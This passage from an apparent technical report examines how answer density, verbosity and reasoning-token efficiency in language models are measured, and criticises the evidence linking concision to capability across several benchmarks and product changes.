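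CPIDR, a program that Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues described in 2008, counts propositions automatically. Propositions correspond roughly to verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, so the program tags each word's part of speech, counts those five kinds and applies rules to correct the total, such as counting an auxiliary verb and its main verb as one proposition. Its proposition densities correlated at 0.97 with the consensus of two human raters, whereas the correlation among five human raters was 0.82.

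No claim decomposer has a record like that. CPIDR also returns the same number every time, and it uses grammar to determine where to stop splitting. But while propositional density is a good measure of how tightly sentences are built, it is a poor measure of how much a reader learns from them. A false proposition counts as much as a true one. Repeating a paragraph doubles both the propositions and the words, so the density stays the same. CPIDR counts the many verbs, adjectives and prepositions in the padded paragraph about nitrogen, but it can't detect that the paragraph keeps making the same point.

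### When density is just length upside down

A ratio can also be misleading when both of its parts are accurate. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian and requested answers in either language. They defined density as the number of keywords per 100 words and used software that extracted at most 30 keywords from each answer.

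| Language of question and answer | Average words | Keywords per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| English, English | 428 | 9.7 |
| Norwegian, Norwegian | 345 | 12.6 |
| Norwegian, English | 268 | 14.3 |
| English, Norwegian | 204 | 20.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues measured density as keywords per 100 words, counting at most 30 keywords per answer. Nearly every answer was long enough to reach that limit, so its score depended only on its length. An answer of 100 words scored 30 and one of 200 words scored 15, whatever they contained. The rank correlation between density and length was almost exactly −1. Measured density doubled when models answered English questions in Norwegian, but this mainly reflects shorter answers. Nguyen and colleagues note the problem and say that the density figures should not count as separate evidence of efficiency.

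The reference lists in *KnowMT-Bench* contain 5.6 facts on average. Once an answer has conveyed every fact on its list, each further token increases the number of tokens per credited fact, even if it adds something true and useful that isn't on the list. Dividing F1@K's recall by length would cause the same problem in long answers, because F1@K stops giving credit after K supported claims.

Two ratios can also correlate because they share a term. Chen and colleagues found that models which use many tokens per correct fact also use many per contradicted fact (R² = 0.79), and they conclude that most models are consistently concise or consistently verbose. However, answer length is the numerator of both ratios, so a good part of that correlation would appear even if the numbers of correct and contradicted facts were unrelated.

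Density can also really fall with length, because people and models tend to put the main points first. A few checks help distinguish this from a measurement artefact.

The first is to look at the claim counts before dividing. If many answers have the same count, or sit at the maximum, there is a limit somewhere. It also helps to fit the curve

claims = c × length^b

across many answers. If b is 1, claims grow in proportion to length and density stays constant. If b is near 0, the count barely responds to length and the ratio is just length inverted. Between A and B, doubling the claims took three times the length, so b is about 0.63. Two answers are far too few for a real estimate, but a value like that over hundreds of answers would mean that longer answers keep adding claims at a falling rate.

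A cruder test is to replace every claim count with the same number and recalculate the densities. If the ranking of the models stays the same, the claim counts did not affect it.

Finally, evaluators can compare equal lengths of text. If the first 300 tokens of B contain 30 supported claims, B is as dense as A over that length, and its lower overall density comes from the text that follows. This is a different fault from loose writing throughout, and it may not be a fault if the reader wanted the extra text.

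### Tokenizers, code, lists and hedges

The denominator of claims per token needs a common unit. Nguyen and colleagues measured all their answers with one tokenizer. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions had 19 per cent fewer words than English answers to English questions, but 31 per cent more tokens. If both sets made 20 claims per answer, the Norwegian answers would have more claims per word (0.058 against 0.047) but fewer per token (0.025 against 0.033). Using one tokenizer for every model, as Chen and colleagues also did, is enough within a single language. No unit is neutral between languages, so it is better to compare each model only with others writing in the same language.

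Code contains few claims in the ordinary sense. Suppose an answer has 150 tokens of explanation with 12 claims, followed by 150 tokens of working code. Its density is 0.08 claims per token without the code and 0.04 with it, so supplying the requested code would halve the model's score. Evaluators have to exclude the code from both the claim count and the token count, and should test separately whether it works.

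The number of claims in a list depends on how finely the decomposer splits it. "Symptoms include fever, cough and fatigue" can count as one claim or three. Wanner and colleagues noticed that one of their methods didn't split phrases joined by "and", and a decomposer like that will undercount the claims of any model that writes compact lists. Bullet points also save tokens by leaving out the subject and verb, which a decomposer has to restore before it can identify a claim.

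Hedges add tokens but few or no claims. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge probably opened in 1932, although sources disagree" might each count as one claim about the date, and the first is much shorter. If the sources do disagree, the second sentence is better, but a density score would push a model towards the first. Checking whether sources support the claim would not necessarily help, since at least one will support the confident version. A careful count would include the disagreement as a separate claim, but a decomposer may well drop it.

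### Surprisal, compression and word overlap

With so much trouble over claims, it is tempting to use a measure that doesn't need them. Surprisal is the usual candidate. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability p based on what came before, and the surprisal of that token is

−log₂ p

measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. The average per token is a kind of density, closely related to the entropy that Hu, Song and colleagues used to measure an answer's information mass. It needs no decomposer and, like entropy, gives low scores to repetition.

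Measuring density by how hard text is to predict gives random text the highest score. If a program picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, no model can average less than 16.6 bits per token when predicting them. Prose in which each token had a one-in-ten chance averages 3.3 bits, so the random text would count as five times as dense. Errors also raise the score, since "The capital of France is Lima" is more surprising than the true statement.

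Compression has the same weakness. This method runs a text through a program like those that make zip files and divides the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive padding shrinks to very little. A random string of letters and spaces shrinks mainly because its alphabet is small. Each of its 27 equally likely characters needs at least 4.75 of the 8 bits that normally store it, so the ratio can't average below 0.59. Long English texts usually compress to well under half their size, so the gibberish again seems to contain more. The length artefact also reappears, because short texts give the program little chance to find patterns and so compress badly. A brief answer therefore looks denser than a long one in the same style.

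Both measures can still be useful for spotting repetition in answers that have already passed a check for sense and accuracy.

Overlap with a reference text avoids the problem with random words. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, introduced OrderProbe, a test in which models unscramble four-character Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions and explain them in one line. They score the density of the explanation as

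density = brevity penalty × ROUGE precision

ROUGE precision is the share of the explanation's wording that also appears in a reference explanation. The brevity penalty, despite its name, lowers the score of explanations that are longer than the reference. Random text would share little wording with the reference and so score close to zero.

Five people rated each of 1,000 explanations, and the rank correlation between their ratings for density and the automatic scores averaged 0.70 across four writing systems. That is decent agreement. Kang and colleagues also wrote different kinds of output for 400 expressions to see how the scores would react:

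| Explanation | Density | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 0.748 | 0.824 |
| Correct but verbose | 0.493 | 0.807 |
| Literal reading, missing the idiom | 0.605 | 0.438 |
| Contradicts the true meaning | 0.561 | 0.366 |
| Unrelated | 0.318 | 0.174 |

A short explanation that gets the meaning backwards scores higher for density than a long one that gets it right, because it can reuse most of the reference's words and add a "not". The accuracy score shows the error, so the two scores work well enough together, but the density score should never be used alone. The method also needs a reference of the right length for every question, which is easy to write for the meaning of an idiom but much harder for advice on a tenancy dispute.

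### When a comparison would be defensible

Because of these problems, claims per token is useful only for comparing models under one fixed procedure, not as a universal scale on which 0.10 is good and 0.05 is bad.

The models should answer the same questions in the same language, with enough questions to yield hundreds of claims per model. One decomposer should split all the answers into claims, followed by a check that removes duplicates and any claim the answer did not make. One tokenizer should count the tokens in all the answers, excluding code. Before seeing any results, evaluators should decide whether to count all claims, only supported ones or only relevant ones, which evidence source to use, and how to treat answers that make no claims. A person should then count the claims in a sample from each model to check for errors that favour a particular style, which matter far more than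 errors that affect all the models equally.

The ranking should also hold under a second decomposer that splits text at a different granularity, as WiCE's and FActScore's do. If it doesn't, the order is unknown. Relative counts varied enough in the studies above that a difference of less than about 15 per cent is best treated as a tie. A twofold difference that holds under both decomposers would be hard to attribute to measurement error.

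Comparing density only makes sense when the answers contain enough information. One way to ensure this is to set a minimum, such as a list of required facts, and compare densities only on questions where both models meet it. Another is to compare answers of similar length, where the denser answer is the one with more supported claims.

The claim count and the length should appear next to the claims-per-token ratio, since a ten-token answer with one supported claim has the same density as answer A.

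## Whether concise answers mark more capable models

A concise model may be more capable, or its developer may just have trained it to write less. Researchers have looked for a link between brevity and ability by comparing different models, by comparing one model's short answers with its long ones, and by making a model write less and observing the effect. These methods can give different results. For example, good students might write longer essays than weak ones even if every student pads most when unsure of the answer.

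### Comparing different models

YapBench, which counts the characters a model writes beyond the shortest adequate answer, is the largest comparison of this kind. Of its 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest typical surplus, at 22.7 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the largest, at 1,427. GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak by recent standards. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 64 per cent correctly and GPT-5 answered 84 per cent.

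Newer models were slightly wordier on average. Borisov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between release date and surplus text among the 57 models whose dates they had. Release date therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, and chance would produce a correlation at least as large about 12 per cent of the time. The results for single companies are also erratic. The surplus for OpenAI's models rose from 51 characters with GPT-4 to 253 with GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 101 with GPT-5 and 87 with GPT-5.2.

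Size is another rough guide to ability, since a company's larger models are usually its stronger ones. The full YapBench results give these surpluses, in characters, for four families:

| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 97 (Opus) | 285 (Sonnet) | 333 (Haiku) |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 251 (mini) | 175 (nano) |
| GPT-4.1 | 168 | 76 (mini) | 105 (nano) |
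| Gemini 2.5 | 540 (Pro) | 211 (Flash) | 476 (Flash-Lite) |

The largest model is the most concise in the first two families and the wordiest in the other two. If ability made models concise, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

A model can also be concise on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 had the smallest surplus of any model on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but wrote 272.5 surplus characters when the prompt was too unclear to answer. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote 27 surplus characters on unclear prompts and 263 on factual questions.

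These results show that a model can be concise without being very capable. They don't rule out a link between concision and capability on harder questions, since nearly every model can answer YapBench's prompts. Borisov and colleagues left out the system prompts that companies add in their own chat products, so answers in those products may differ in length.

### Comparing one model's short and long answers

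Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested 14 models on five sets of questions that require knowledge or reasoning. They looked for answers that used more words than necessary, such as by repeating the question, being ambiguous or listing too many possibilities. They call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

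Every model in the study gave some wordy answers on every set of questions, even though the prompts asked for concise ones. According to Borisov and colleagues, who summarise the study, about half of GPT-4's answers to some tasks were wordy. Wordy answers were much less accurate than concise ones, and the models were less certain of them. The gap in accuracy did not shrink as models became more capable.

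Wordiness can therefore be a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues replaced a model's wordy answers with answers from other models. For a Mistral model, this cut the share of wordy answers on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, from 64 to 16 per cent.

But this doesn't show that the extra words cause mistakes, because hard questions can lead to both. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and length makes no difference to accuracy within either group:

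| Questions | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 97 of 130 (75%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |

The short answers score 28 points higher overall only because the model wrote most of its long answers to hard questions, so shortening the long answers would not make any of them correct.

The radiology study found almost no relationship between length and accuracy. When the models saw only the question and the options, the median length was 280 tokens for correct answers and 256 for incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, since a randomly chosen correct answer would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52 per cent of the time.

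Question difficulty could also be hiding a real effect. Hard questions may lead to longer answers and more mistakes, while on any one question a fuller explanation may be more likely to reach the right option. Those two effects might cancel out. The medians also pool all 34 models, so they mix differences between models with differences among a single model's answers.

In a separate condition, Farajiamiri and colleagues gave every model the same report of relevant medical evidence along with each question. Average accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent, and the median length of correct answers rose to 660 tokens. Incorrect answers written with the report were about as long, with a median of 668 tokens. The evidence probably increased both length and accuracy, so the difference between the two conditions does not show that longer answers are generally more accurate.

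Researchers could remove the effect of question difficulty by collecting many answers from one model to the same question. Even then, an early mistake might make an answer both rambling and wrong. They have to change the length itself to find out whether it affects correctness.

### Telling models to be brief

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports large gains from requiring brief answers. Hakim first tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7 per cent), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points.

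Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, using an ordinary prompt and two that asked for shorter responses. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics, at most 10 words for questions about a passage, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. The other asked for the answer alone.

With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent, while the small models' fell from 84.4 to 81.3 per cent. When the models gave only the answer, the large ones scored 61.7 per cent and the small ones about 69.5, so a short explanation was better than none for both groups.

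The results differed a lot between benchmarks. A negative number here means that the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt (points) | Small models' lead, brief prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
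| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim argues that long answers lead large models into mistakes and that brevity reveals an ability they already had. That may be true of some problems, but the design makes the effect look bigger than it is. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly with the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. Spread over all 1,485 problems, the gain is about 2 points. Hakim didn't test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, and a 2.2-point loss for the large models there would cancel the gain. The two reversals are based on only 24 problems. Hakim also notes that the chosen large models had an unusually big disadvantage to begin with, and calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound.

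The brief prompts changed the format as well as the length. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for a letter. The scoring program searched for a letter and marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear one. On ARC-Easy, a deficit of 71.4 points means the large models scored at most 28.6 per cent, which is close to guessing among four options. Many of their answers probably didn't name an option in a form the program recognised, since models of that size are unlikely to do so badly on school science questions.

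BoolQ provides a rough check because its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and it is the one benchmark where the gap didn't narrow. Hakim suggests that questions about a passage need more elaboration, but the fixed format would explain the result equally well. A hand check of 200 random responses found that the program had read 98.5 per cent correctly. This is reassuring about the scoring in general, but the remaining errors would be concentrated in problems chosen because the large models failed them.

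GSM8K is a cleaner test because neither prompt specified how to present the numerical answer. The large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead on it. This fits Hakim's account, but with only 13 problems the result is only suggestive.

The small models' modest loss is also hard to interpret, because the instruction shortened their answers by only 15 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the large models. They may have lost little because they largely did not follow the instruction.

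### Rules that shorten answers by accident

*One Token Away from Collapse*, the experiment with trivial rules described earlier, found losses instead of gains. Its rules, such as bans on commas or the word "the", didn't require brevity, but the models wrote much less.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o, fell in all seven of the chat models they tested. The loss ranged from 17 per cent for a small Mistral model to 48 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models did not always lose less, as Llama 3.3 70B lost 35 per cent and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 26 per cent.

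The models could have written fuller answers under the same rules. In a follow-up with ten prompts, the researchers let each model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", while keeping it comprehensive. The table shows how much of the original length survived on average:

| Model | Rule given with the question | Rule applied in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
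| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

These figures measure length rather than the number of claims, and the rewriting prompt explicitly called for comprehensive text. Still, at least two of the models could produce long answers without the banned items, so the rule had changed how much they attempted to write.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. They ran the same test on the raw versions of the three models. Comprehensiveness rose by 7 per cent for Qwen and fell by 8 per cent for Llama and 11 per cent for Mistral, with no consistent pattern across the rules. The raw models gave less comprehensive answers to begin with, scoring around 6 out of 10 where the chatbots scored 8 or 9, so their scores had less room to fall. But that doesn't explain why the raw Qwen model improved slightly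 while the chatbot version lost nearly half its comprehensiveness.

Their oddest result came from a rule that banned only conversational openers such as "Certainly!". Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 and its comprehensiveness fell by 40 per cent, while Llama's comprehensiveness fell by 18 per cent. The researchers suggest that the opener had become a cue for a long, detailed answer, and that without it the model switched to a different style. Whatever the reason, the same model, with the same knowledge, wrote answers four times as long when the rule was absent.

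The two sets of experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. Hakim's problems each had one right answer, so text that didn't help the model reach it was useless or harmful. The questions in *One Token Away from Collapse* asked for explanations, comparisons and advice, and a shorter answer usually covered less. OpenAI's HealthBench tests fit the second pattern, since the same models earned more rubric points when the company set them to write more.

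### Making models concise through training data

Developers can also make a model concise by choosing its training examples. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* with models that answer questions about images. They work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so they have an interest in the result, but their main comparison is well controlled. At each of three model sizes, they trained one model on a public dataset and another on their curated version of it, kept everything else the same, and tested both on 20 benchmarks.

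| Parameters | Average tokens, public data | Average tokens, curated data | Accuracy, public data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

The curated models wrote 25 to 45 per cent less and were 12 to 14 points more accurate. When their responses were brief, it was almost never because they had declined to answer.

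The curated data was more accurate as well as more concise, so this result doesn't show whether brevity itself improves accuracy. When Leavitt and colleagues used a regression to compare answers of equal length, the curated models still led by an estimated 17.6 points in accuracy (95 per cent interval 13.3 to 21.8). By that estimate, the shorter answers contributed almost nothing to the gain. To isolate the effect of brevity, someone would have to train a model on the same curated facts written at greater length.

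The experiment shows that a model can give shorter answers and do better on these tests. But the tests mostly call for very short answers. The median answer from the largest curated model was three tokens long, so many of its answers were just a letter, a number or a word. These averages are therefore weak evidence of how well a concise model would explain something.

Leavitt and colleagues sorted 18 of the benchmarks by task into eight groups, such as counting, charts and mathematics. At the two larger sizes, the models trained on public data did worse than those trained on curated data in every group. The gap ranged from 2.6 to 54.9 points and was largest on locating objects in an image, where the wordier model often failed to write valid coordinates.

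They also compared the curated models with Qwen3.5, whose output includes long reasoning. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 won clearly in four of the eight groups and led by 17.1 points in mathematics. At 4 billion, it won clearly only in reading text and documents, by 2.9 points. The curated model won four groups by up to 9.6 points, but Qwen3.5 was still slightly more accurate overall at that size, at 70.4 per cent to 69.1. The models came from different companies and differed in much more than length, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the matched pairs.

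Image descriptions show why brevity can look good or bad depending on the test. One benchmark, CAPability, checks whether a description mentions the objects it should. DetailCaps checks whether the things a description mentions are right. Here are the scores at 2 billion parameters, out of 100:

| Model | CAPability (objects mentioned) | DetailCaps (statements supported) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated data | 67.2 | 90.1 |
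| Public data | 66.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.3 | 79.9 |

Qwen3.5 mentioned more of what was there but also made more errors. The 4-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. In the matched pair, curation shortened the descriptions by 59 per cent and reduced invented things per description by 19 per cent, without lowering either score. Leavitt and colleagues attribute the drop in invented things to the shorter text, since a model that mentions less has fewer chances to make something up.

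In each of the study's matched pairs, the more accurate model gave shorter answers. But across all 14 models, longer average output went with somewhat higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.42. Leaving out the two Qwen3.5 models, which reason at length, lowers the correlation to about 0.11. Readers could not tell from the 14-model comparison alone that better training data could produce much shorter answers.

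### Length as a product setting

Companies treat answer length as adjustable. Some of OpenAI's models have a verbosity setting that developers can change from high to low to get shorter answers from the same model.

Instructions can have a similar effect. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses" with lists and tables. It recommends that developers specify the style they want, and supplies a prompt that asks for clear, concise paragraphs. Yet GPT-6 Astra gave the shortest HealthBench answers of the six OpenAI models compared earlier. Whether a model seems wordy or concise can depend on the task and on what it is compared with.

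When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, it promised shorter answers. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5.5 Instant is now the default* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the model also made over 50 per cent fewer false statements in high-stakes situations. Because both improvements arrived together, as with the curated image models, users can't tell whether the shorter style had anything to do with the accuracy.

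Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case where asking for less text did harm. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than the model before it, so on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (the steps where it runs a command or opens a file) and to 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more.

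Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality from the brevity instruction. After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic tested more broadly, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The users' complaints are weaker evidence against brevity, because Anthropic also traced them to a cut in the default amount of reasoning in March and a bug that deleted some of the model's earlier reasoning.

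A 3 per cent drop on one test is small, and Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error, though finding it for two models makes it a little more convincing. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems", which suggests that some of the text was useful. The limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause of the drop, but this is a guess because Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the two limits. An agent can refer back to what it wrote a few steps earlier, so a note about why a test failed may help it fix the code. A cap on the final summary would come too late to affect the code.

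The episode shows the risk of judging a brevity instruction on only a few tests, because the model may need text that a user would skip.

### Capability or style?

The strongest evidence that length is a matter of style is that it can change greatly without a comparable change in ability. GLM-4.5 wrote 1,427 surplus characters on YapBench, GLM-4.6 wrote 931 and GLM-4.7 wrote 66. Greater knowledge is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the questions were as easy as naming the capital of Australia. The developer may have changed the style on purpose or as a side effect of other training.

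YapBench also tests some models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually makes a model better at hard problems, so if ability shortened answers, switching reasoning on should shorten them too. Its effect was inconsistent. Reasoning cut the surplus in DeepSeek V3.2's visible answers from 426 characters to 215, but raised Qwen Plus's from 267 to 800 and left Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged at 97 and 99.

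There is still a reasonable case that more capable models write more concisely. If models write more when they are unsure, as Zhang and colleagues found, a model that knows more should be unsure less often and so write shorter answers. YapBench couldn't detect this because its factual questions leave little room for doubt. Experts can also often find the one relevant point where a novice lists everything that might matter, and something similar is probably true of models.

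But the effect would have to be large to be detectable despite differences in style. In the radiology study, the median lengths of correct and incorrect answers differed by about 9 per cent, and the correct ones were longer. Removing a conversational opener changed the length of Qwen's answers by a factor of four. When two models' answers differ severalfold in length, training and instructions are the more plausible explanation, and there is no particular reason to think the model with shorter answers is more capable.

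Ability should be easier to compare when models have the same length limit. Researchers could give several models the same hard questions with limits such as 50, 150 and 400 words, check that the answers are that long, and measure accuracy and the number of relevant, supported claims at each length. A model that fits more of these claims into 50 words than other models would be showing skill at selection, even if it writes 400 words without a limit. Hakim's experiment comes closest to this, but the small models barely shortened their answers, and it used problems that large models had already failed.

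## Reasoning tokens and token efficiency

Padding in a visible answer wastes the reader's time, but the reasoning tokens before it, which the reader may never see, can be worth generating because working through a problem often makes the answer more accurate. They are wasteful if the model could have done as well with fewer.

Developers can often choose how much a model reasons through an effort setting. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tried all five settings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

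| Effort | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium added 9 points and used about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from extra high to max added 2 points and used 22 million more. The wait for the first word of the answer grew from 3 seconds at low effort to 200 at max.

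### What Artificial Analysis calls verbosity

Artificial Analysis' September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the output tokens used to run the index under the label "Verbosity". The total includes both reasoning and answer tokens from every benchmark. Astra used 42 million, against a median of 62 million for models in the same price range, so the firm called it "fairly concise".

This total differs from verbosity, in the sense of text beyond what a request needs, because it rises by the same amount whether a model rambles to a user, checks a proof or writes a program that the task required. Most of the index also doesn't resemble chat. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models can use tools in six of the nine current benchmarks, and those six carry 70 per cent of the weight. The tasks include changing open-source software and doing scientific work in a terminal.

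The firm also publishes an average per task:

tokens per task = sum over benchmarks of [weight × (output tokens on the benchmark / number of tasks in it)]

The total and the average can give different impressions. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of the 3,000 questions in the index's knowledge test, and 100,000 on each of its 91 office projects. The projects take 9.1 million tokens in total, about three times as many as the questions. Both benchmarks have a weight of 15 per cent, so the projects contribute 15,000 tokens to the average and the questions only 150. A model that saves tokens mainly on long projects will improve its average much more than its total.

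### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, gave both it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 points. At max effort, Astra used about 10 per cent fewer output tokens per task than Sol.

The difference was much larger on the firm's separate index for coding agents, where Astra scored 2 points more than Sol with a third of the tokens. Both ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Astra also scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with a fifth of the tokens. That comparison is less controlled because Opus ran at its extra high setting in Anthropic's own software and has a different tokenizer, though a tokenizer alone couldn't explain a factor of five.

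Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of the benchmarks in the Intelligence Index. On the new version, Astra at max effort scores 57 instead of 61 and uses 54.3 million tokens instead of 42 million, while the median has risen to 65.4 million. Because the same model uses a different number of tokens when the tasks change, token counts from different versions of the index are not comparable.

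GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that all but one of the models on the Pareto frontier for output tokens per task are OpenAI's. A model is on that frontier if no other model scores at least as well with fewer tokens. The exception is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which also has the highest score.

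### Equal scores, equal effort and the bill

Astra uses a third as many tokens at medium effort as at max, so comparisons of token efficiency need to account for the effort setting. The setting is easy to overlook because Astra defaults to medium, while its headline figures are for max. Settings with the same name, such as "high", may also differ between companies. It is safer to run each model at several settings and compare token counts where the scores are equal.

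A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, and the cost per task on the Intelligence Index rose by 75 per cent. If output had been the only cost, using 0.9 times as many tokens at 2.5 times the price would have raised it by 125 per cent. All the prices rose by the same factor, so Astra must also have saved on input. On the coding index, the two models cost about the same because Astra's larger saving in tokens offset its higher price.

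Reasoning can add to input costs as well as output costs, because an agent's earlier reasoning may be sent back to the model. Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) describes this happening with Kimi K3, a model that Fireworks hosts and has retrained. On every turn, the software resends all the earlier reasoning, and the customer pays for it again. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each of 20 turns. It writes 20,000 tokens in total, but the software resends 190,000, because the second turn includes 1,000 tokens of earlier reasoning, the third 2,000, and so on up to 19,000. At K3's list prices, the output costs 30 cents. The resent reasoning costs another 57 cents at the ordinary input price, or about 6 cents at the discounted price for text already in the provider's cache. Cutting the reasoning on each turn by 40 per cent would cut both costs by 40 per cent.

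### Longer reasoning on basic mathematics

Extra reasoning is easiest to call wasteful when the problem is simple. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMThinkBench, which has 14 tasks such as sorting a list of numbers, adding them up or counting the odd ones. It generates new numbers for each test, so models can't have memorised the answers.

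For several models, raising the reasoning effort barely improved accuracy. GPT-5 scored 97 per cent at both medium and high effort, as did OpenAI's o3 at low, medium and high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92 per cent both with reasoning switched off and with the largest allowance, and 93 per cent at its best setting. Scores this high leave little room for improvement. Long reasoning is wasted on easy sums, but it can help on harder work, where Astra gained 14 points between low and max effort.

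Across 53 models, Srivastava and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning often fails, because reasoning models write far more and sometimes score lower. Their main example is Microsoft's Phi-4. But their own results include pairs that point the other way:

| Model without long reasoning | Model with long reasoning | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | 379 to 6,066 | 78.9% to 72.2% |
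| Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 292 to 3,172 | 54.6% to 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 14B | 260 to 3,608 | 63.7% to 86.5% |

The Qwen models belong to different generations, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, long reasoning was associated with a gain of 16 points in one pair and 23 in another. The loss for Phi-4 looks more like a fault in that model than a general pattern.

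The reasoning models did badly when Srivastava and colleagues cut off their output at 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.2 to 53.5 per cent, and the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 69.5 to 44.3 per cent. A model can fail under such a limit simply because it hasn't finished. With the limit in place, Phi-4-reasoning's responses averaged about 1,014 tokens, which means that nearly all of them reached it. More than half were still marked correct, which suggests that the model had often found the answer early and would have continued for thousands of tokens.

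The researchers read about 5,000 responses and found evidence that supports this. The long responses contained a lot of repeated checking, self-contradiction and irrelevant exploration. On one division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its result three times for no benefit. Asking Phi-4-reasoning to be concise cut its tokens by 63 per cent but reduced its accuracy, and it still wrote almost six times as much as Phi-4.

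LLMThinkBench combines accuracy A and token efficiency E into an Overthinking Score, for which higher is better:

E = 1 − (T − Tmin) / (Tmax − Tmin)

score = 2AE / (A + E)

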